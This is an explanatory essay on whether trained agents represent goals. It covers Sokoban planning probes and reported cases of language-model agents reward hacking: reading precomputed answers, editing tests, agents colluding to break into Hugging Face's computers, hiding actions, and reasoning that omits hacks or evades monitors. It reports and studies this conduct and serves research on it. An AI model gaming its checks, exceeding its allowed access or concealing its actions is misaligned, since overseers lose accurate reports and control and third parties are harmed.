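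Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans would represent, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The values depend on what the agent will do later in the game, so they are not visible on the board.

The researchers looked for representations of future moves using linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. For each of five possible values *k*, the probe has 32 weights, w_k, and calculates the score w_k · g from the 32 activations g at a square. It predicts the value with the highest score. With only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, the probe has little capacity to solve a puzzle by itself. The probes predicted future moves far better than similar probes that received the board directly, so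 much of the information must have come from the network's own processing.

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at once, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, it first produced an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it reassigned boxes to other targets. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks.

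A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also edited the plans. To make the network represent value *k* at a square, they added the probe's weights to the stored numbers:

g′ = g + w_k.

Adding the probe's weight vector w_k to the agent's activations raises the probe's score for *k* by w_k · w_k, the sum of the squared weights. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 to test edits to the agent's own path and 200 to test edits to a box's path. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with vectors from random probes.

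| Edited layer | Agent takes long route | With random edits | Box takes long route | With random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results answer much of the objection about perception. The network received the same board, but changing its representation of future moves changed what the agent did. The researchers supplied only the first direction of the long route, and the network computed the rest. The agent took a different route but still solved the puzzle, as we would expect if the route was a means to that outcome.

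Those levels were simple and handmade. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested edits to a similar network on difficult levels from a standard collection. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action to match in 49.3 per cent of cases on average. The rate rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for at least one of the three other directions without trapping the box. Failed edits often would have pushed a box against a wall that it later had to move away from. When the researchers stopped imposing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one.

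The failures and recoveries suggest that the pushes served the goal of getting boxes onto targets. But the researchers edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the network's activity still reflected the old plan, and this conflict may simply have made the edits less effective.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in the network from the 2024 study. They could read the plan without a probe. In some channels, a high value at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, and other channels represent the agent's moves in the same way.

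The researchers erased what 59 of these "path channels" had stored from earlier moves, and the network's solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

The network builds a route by passing high values from one square to the next, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If the route hits a wall, the wall produces a negative value that spreads back along the route and weakens it until another can take over. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks that they trained from different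 random weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They liken the path values to estimates of how good each move is. In training, the agent loses 0.1 points for every step, but the path values don't fall as a route gets longer. The agent tends to take shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

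This fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens computations about the task, which need not be about reward. The plan is about boxes and targets, and the penalty for each step influenced it only by affecting how the agent chooses between routes.

It is less clear how closely the network resembles a search program. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to look for the predicted values of plans and did not find them. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later finding that routes compete is compatible with this, because the network may compare parts of routes by the strength of their activity without predicting the total reward of a complete plan. Murphy's program, by contrast, played out each candidate's futures before choosing.

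The last part of a planned route represents a push that will get a box on to a target, and the network keeps or discards the earlier parts according to whether the route works. Getting one box on to one target can be an end, so this is good evidence that a policy without language can represent outcomes and the means to them. It also counts against extending the objection about perception to the targets, by saying that the network only detects them and its weights happen to build routes from them. None of the experiments isolated a single state that stands for "all the boxes are on targets", and the network's overall goal may be spread across many weights.

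### Walking in circles

The Sokoban agent also often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it does this to gain time for planning. Its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle, and they improved faster while it walked.

To test this explanation, they gave the network extra thinking time before the agent's first move by running it on the same picture for six steps without carrying out its actions. About 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. In another experiment, they replaced a circle the agent was about to start with an equal number of these thinking steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent's next moves matched those it had made after the circle for at least 30 steps.

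This is close to the counterfactual test on a frozen policy, and the circling passes because most of the reason for it seems to disappear once the network has the extra time. The researchers also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced many of their circling steps with waiting, so the behaviour also passes the test when agents are retrained.

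Even so, the network need not represent a lack of time or predict that walking will help. The agent may wander whenever no planned push is strong enough to control its next move. Extra ticks would then stop the wandering by strengthening the plan. The agent also walks in circles until the time limit in levels it has made unsolvable, where more planning can't help. Training may have kept the wandering because it gave plans time to form, in which case gaining time would be the wandering's selected function. A behaviour can therefore pass the counterfactual test even if the policy doesn't represent the outcome the experimenter supplied.

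### What these networks imply about the classic exploits

The Sokoban network has about 1.29 million weights, fewer than the network that found the Q*bert bug, so the Q*bert network was not too small to plan. Its very short memory doesn't rule out planning either, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a common type of network with no memory of earlier moves. They found further evidence in a recurrent network that played a small version of Pac-Man.

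A better reason for doubt is that the older games may not have rewarded planning enough. The standard Sokoban training set has 900,000 levels, and an early mistake can make any of them unsolvable. The boat could beat the average human score by repeating one circle in one lagoon, for which a fixed habit would have been enough. It is riskier to assume that the hide-and-seek players represented no outcomes, because they trained in varied arenas, had a memory, and benefited from preparing before the seekers could move.

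None of these studies examined a network that exploits a bug, and the original reports on the boat and the Q*bert network do not analyze whether those networks represent goals. It is therefore plausible, but untested, that such networks represent no goal.

Researchers could use the Sokoban method on a seeker that rides boxes in an arena with two shelters. They would train a probe to predict, from the network's memory before the seeker reached the ramp, which shelter it would enter. They would then edit that part of the memory to indicate the other shelter, leaving the seeker's observations unchanged. If the seeker rode the box to the other shelter, and found another route there when a wall blocked its first one, riding the box would be a means of getting in. If the edit only made its movements erratic, a chain of habits would remain the simpler explanation.

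## Language-model agents that write down their hacks

Some language-model agents write out a plan to cheat before they carry it out. A language model is a network trained to predict text, and an agent built on one can also run programs, edit files and read the results. Many recent models first work through a task step by step in written reasoning, also called a chain of thought. The agent may state in this reasoning what outcome it is after and explain how a hack, the usual word for an exploit by such an agent, would bring it about. The recording of the boat in its lagoon contains no such reasoning. But a written plan is good evidence about a hack only if it is connected to why the agent acted.

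### Plans to beat the scorer

In March 2025, OpenAI published an early example in which its coding agents wrote down plans to defeat their unit tests, the short programs that check whether code works. The researchers had a second model read the agents' reasoning, as Šekrst (2026) recounts in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar behaviour in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. METR is an independent organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do, partly by giving them programming and research tasks that a computer scores. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and the scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned it. It also kept the scorer from measuring its running time properly. A comment o3 left in the code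 openly described the shortcut.

METR detected hacks in 0.7 per cent of runs by an earlier version of o3 on one large set of tasks. On a second set, hacks were more than 43 times as common, or about 30 per cent of runs, and in one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the second set because it could see the whole scoring function. This made the function easier to get around, and seeing it may also have led o3 to think of cheating.

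METR contrasts these cases with CoastRunners. The agent steering the boat had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant the game to be played, whereas o3 could describe what its users wanted. After o3 had produced one plan to hack, METR asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all 10 times. On some other tasks it reliably said that its hacks did fit. METR asked only after o3 had produced the plan, so the answers show that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it considered the user's wishes when it chose the plan.

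By June 2026 cheating was common enough to disrupt METR's main measure of ability, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating.

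| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates the largest figure with nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. This definition, like that of specification gaming, doesn't depend on the model's reasons. The figures therefore show how much cheating could raise the score, but not whether GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to raise it.

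### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

The best evidence of a shared motive comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) analyses more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that include written reasoning.

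Many of these agents had tasks that no one could complete honestly, because the specified flaw didn't give access to the flag. Within hours they found a way to work out the flags without using that flaw. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool that check. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would reveal how the scorer worked. METR concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and not by a wish to steal answers.

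On this account, a passing score was the end and fooling the scorer was a means to it. Breaking into Hugging Face was a means of learning how to fool the scorer. Any harm to the company was a side effect, since the agents learned nothing from it.

The incident also provided part of a counterfactual test. Hundreds of agents joined the attack even though they already had a way to get the flags, so getting the flags was probably not the reason for it. Publishing the scorer's code beforehand would have removed most of the reason for the attack, but nobody tested this.

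The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any check on how they obtained a flag, so a correct flag would have been enough. What the agents wrote about the scorer explains the attack better than how the scorer actually worked, which suggests that they were acting on a represented belief. Habit may have contributed, because OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. But a fixed habit doesn't easily explain why hundreds of agents left other projects and joined the attack once one of them found a way in.

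Some agents also wrote about the risks of their hacks. An agent might volunteer to take down the program it was supposed to attack, to test whether the system would then load an easier version that the agents had prepared. If this didn't work, the agent couldn't get the original program back and would almost certainly fail its own task. The risk to its task was a foreseen side effect, because the agent would have had just as much reason to run the test if it could have restored the program afterwards.

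Taking such risks for the group fits poorly with the simple claim that each agent wanted a high score for itself. But a successful test might have helped the volunteer too, and the agents that recruited volunteers looked for ones with little left to lose. METR also found that agents recognised attacking Hugging Face as outside their assignment. They joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

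METR's conclusions about motives are very uncertain. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

### What happens when the instructions change

Researchers can test a language model's reasons by changing what they tell it, without moving targets or rebuilding a simulator. METR added different instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. It also planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, though METR thinks o3 could probably tell the situation was contrived.

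If o3 had cheated because the request was unclear, the added instructions should have reduced the cheating. The result is therefore evidence against a misunderstanding, but o3 could still have been either pursuing a high score or following a habit from training. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, and thinks that training had rewarded cheating on similar tasks and the behaviour carried over.

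In another task, the agent often wrote code to read a set of answers that didn't exist. It may have wrongly believed the answers were there and tried to read them as a means of passing, or training may have left it with a habit of looking for answers in tasks of that kind.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and alters the tests so that they contradict the written description. In one task, a function has to count the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. For one range the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. An agent can pass only by violating the description, so its pass rate is also its cheating rate. When a single expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of tasks from real software projects and 2.9 per cent of shorter programming problems.

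Agents cheated much less when the researchers allowed them to leave the tests failing. On the shorter problems, the strictest instructions told an agent that found a faulty test to stop and explain the fault, not write code to get round it. On the software projects, agents could end the task by asking for a person to step in. The figures below, for both kinds of task, are for tests that contradicted each other.

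| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest instructions | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to ask for a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for a person | o3 | 49% | 12% |

An agent that asked for human help gave up its chance of passing. If GPT-5 had cared only about passing, this option would have been useless to it, yet its cheating fell by about five-sixths. GPT-5 may have cheated as a means of finishing the job in a way the user would accept, and stopping became another way to do that once the instructions allowed it. The option may also have changed what GPT-5 was trying to do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less to the option.

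This may help explain why METR's instructions had so little effect on o3. METR told it not to cheat, but apparently didn't tell it that failing was acceptable. The tasks also differed, and METR's could be solved honestly, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The ImpossibleBench experiments changed what counted as an acceptable result, which is closer to Murphy's correction of his program's objective than to the counterfactual test. That test would secure a pass by another route, for example by telling the agent that the system had already recorded a pass and that the code would now go to users.

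OpenAI's models used four kinds of hack on the software projects with contradictory tests. In some runs they changed the tests, and in others they wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests. The variety of hacks from OpenAI's models suggests that passing the tests was their goal, although training could also have strengthened several separate habits.

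Zhong and colleagues also made the tests read-only, which was especially effective against Claude Opus 4.1. They enforced the restriction by restoring the original tests during scoring, so the model may not always have known that its usual method no longer worked. The result therefore may not mean that the model had only one habit and no alternative when that habit failed.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, an agent had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of a missing article. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of such inventions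 fell to 7 per cent for Grok and below 3 per cent for every other model. The scoring code was supposed to check for an answer to every task, so unless the researchers also changed that, the models gave up a high score once they were allowed to skip tasks.

In another setting, a customer service agent is supposed to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers measure gaming by how much more often the agent omits the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. An agent protecting its rating would have a reason to treat the two groups differently, whereas simple forgetting would affect both. But an agent that represented nothing about ratings might also omit the link more often for angry customers, because their anger triggered a shorter goodbye.

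Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much models reasoned before acting. More reasoning might lead a model to reconsider an impulsive hack, or it might help the model find a deliberate one. Every model with adjustable reasoning gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, but the effect was weak, and each model gamed less at the high setting in at least one environment. The two Claude models gamed most, or tied for most, when they did no written reasoning at all. So a model can hack without writing a plan first, and even when it does write one, the hack may not have depended on it.

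### Hacks that models don't mention

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influences their answers. They added hints to questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it. Later accounts differ, with Šekrst putting the rate well under 20 per cent and Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, reporting rates as low as 25 per cent for some kinds of hint. The researchers also trained models with reinforcement learning in environments with loopholes, and the models used the hacks far more often than they mentioned them. Šekrst notes that this happened even though the training didn't penalise models for mentioning hacks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on shortcuts without a matching rise in disclosure.

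Sometimes the reasoning gives a different explanation for the act. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies "silent reward hacking", in which a model asked to repair faulty code submits a stored list of the answers the tests expect, while its reasoning describes a genuine analysis of the bug. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would conclude that the model had been trying to fix the code.

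A plausible explanation can also hide a hack without being a deliberate lie. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a program prefer new setting names to old ones, but the altered test required the old ones. It wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Opus 4.1 invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

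Young extended the Anthropic study to 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, some of them about the grader. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. For each of these, Young searched the model's reasoning and its final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
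|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in the models' reasoning about 88 per cent of the time, apparently a much higher rate of disclosure than in the Anthropic results, though much of the difference could come from the method. A word such as "grader" counts as a mention even if the stated plan is to ignore the grader, and Young reports that the choice of classifier alone can shift such rates by up to 30 percentage points.

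The cases that don't mention the hint are uncertain too, because a model can pick the hinted answer by mistake and have no influence to disclose. On a question with four options, a model that ignored the hint and chose a wrong answer at random would match the hint a third of the time. Young's clearest result is that final answers leave out a great deal that appears in the reasoning. For hints about the grader, 56.2 per cent of 2,854 cases mentioned the hint only in the reasoning. The study didn't train models to hack, so it doesn't repeat that part of Anthropic's work.

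The complexity of a hack may explain why OpenAI's coding agents wrote down their plans and Anthropic's models mostly did not. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often reveal their intention when a hack takes many steps and a lot of exploration, but often say nothing when it is simple. Similarly, METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also remove the admission while the hack remains.

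In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' written reasoning was sometimes more reliable than the record of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts, agents disguised their actions, mostly in small tests of the technique. They didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests that they may have learned not to because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning.

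### Part of the computation or a manner of speaking

One view is that the written plan is part of the computation that produces the hack. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece is added to its input for the next, so its input includes the plan when it acts. If the task is too complicated to work out in one step, the model can write down intermediate results and build on them, as a person does with long division on paper.

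The other view is that the written plan only imitates human writing. People who cheat often explain what they are doing and why, and a model trained on many such explanations can produce similar ones. Šekrst compares the reasoning of stronger models to a press release issued after the decision. On this view, training rewards explanations that people find acceptable, whether or not they describe what happened inside the network.

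The two views make different predictions about what would happen if someone changed the text. The overall probability of a hack is

P(hack | task) = Σ P(text | task) × P(hack | task, text),

where the sum covers every piece of reasoning the model might write. The first factor is the probability that it writes that reasoning, and the second is the probability that it hacks after doing so. Suppose a model writes a plan to hack half the time and a plan to work honestly the other half. If it hacks 90 per cent of the time after the first plan and 10 per cent after the second, the overall rate is

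0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If the agent hacks half the time whichever plan it has written, the overall rate is also 0.5. Counting hacks alone therefore can't distinguish this case from the first, in which the plan affects whether the agent hacks.

A researcher can test whether a model used its written plan or had already settled on the hack by replacing the plan with an edited one and letting the frozen model continue. This is easier than editing a Sokoban network's activations, which first requires finding the plan, because an ordinary language model receives inserted reasoning in the same form as its own. Ideally the edit would change only the stated reason. For example, the researcher could replace "the scorer checks only the format" with "the scorer also checks the content". A model that used the plan should then look for another method or do the work, while one that had already settled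 on the hack would continue with it.

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic made related edits to models' reasoning on ordinary questions, adding mistakes and rewording steps. Šekrst reports that models varied widely in how much their answers depended on the written reasoning, and that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger, more capable models. Other researchers removed the information in individual reasoning steps from a model's weights and found that only some steps within a single piece of reasoning affected the answer.

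Evidence from inside models gives some support to the second view. Anthropic researchers traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. Young cites a 2026 study that used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early, then keep reasoning in writing as though they were still deciding. The early part of the text may still have helped produce the answer.

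Šekrst also compares models to epilepsy patients who had surgery to separate their brain hemispheres. When experimenters showed the word "walk" only to one patient's right hemisphere, the patient got up and walked. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, hadn't seen the word but readily supplied a reason for walking. The comparison shows that a fluent explanation can come from a process that had no access to the cause, but not that this usually happens in people or language models.

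The finding that complicated hacks tend to appear in the text supports the first view. So does another result that Šekrst reports, that the text influences the answer more when a problem requires more computation and when the model has been trained to reason. The Hugging Face attack took days and involved many agents, which had to share discoveries in writing before others could use them, so it is hard to see how the messages could have had no effect on the attack. A model can probably special-case one test without writing anything down, so its stated reason for doing so deserves less trust.

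The views are also less opposed than they look, because where a model's words came from doesn't settle whether they helped produce the act. A model may have learned from people to write "I could satisfy the test without fixing the bug", but once the sentence is in its input, it can still influence what the model does next. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps people take to think through a problem is a kind of reasoning, because it can produce new information. People also learn how to reason aloud from one another.

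It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning makes models plan more hacks or only mention more of them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before this training and one from after, and the rate of gaming was 32 to 170 per cent higher after training. The trained models also wrote more often about facts that made gaming possible, for example that they could score well without knowing what the task was. The researchers can't say whether the earlier models had considered the same facts without writing them down.

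Written plans may also become less informative as models gain control over what they write. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra also uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation without writing it out. If that is right, some steps that earlier models had to put into words may no longer appear in the text.

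These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, so it may have less misconduct to disclose. But METR had warned in June that a large drop in misconduct in future models might mean they had learned to hide it. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.
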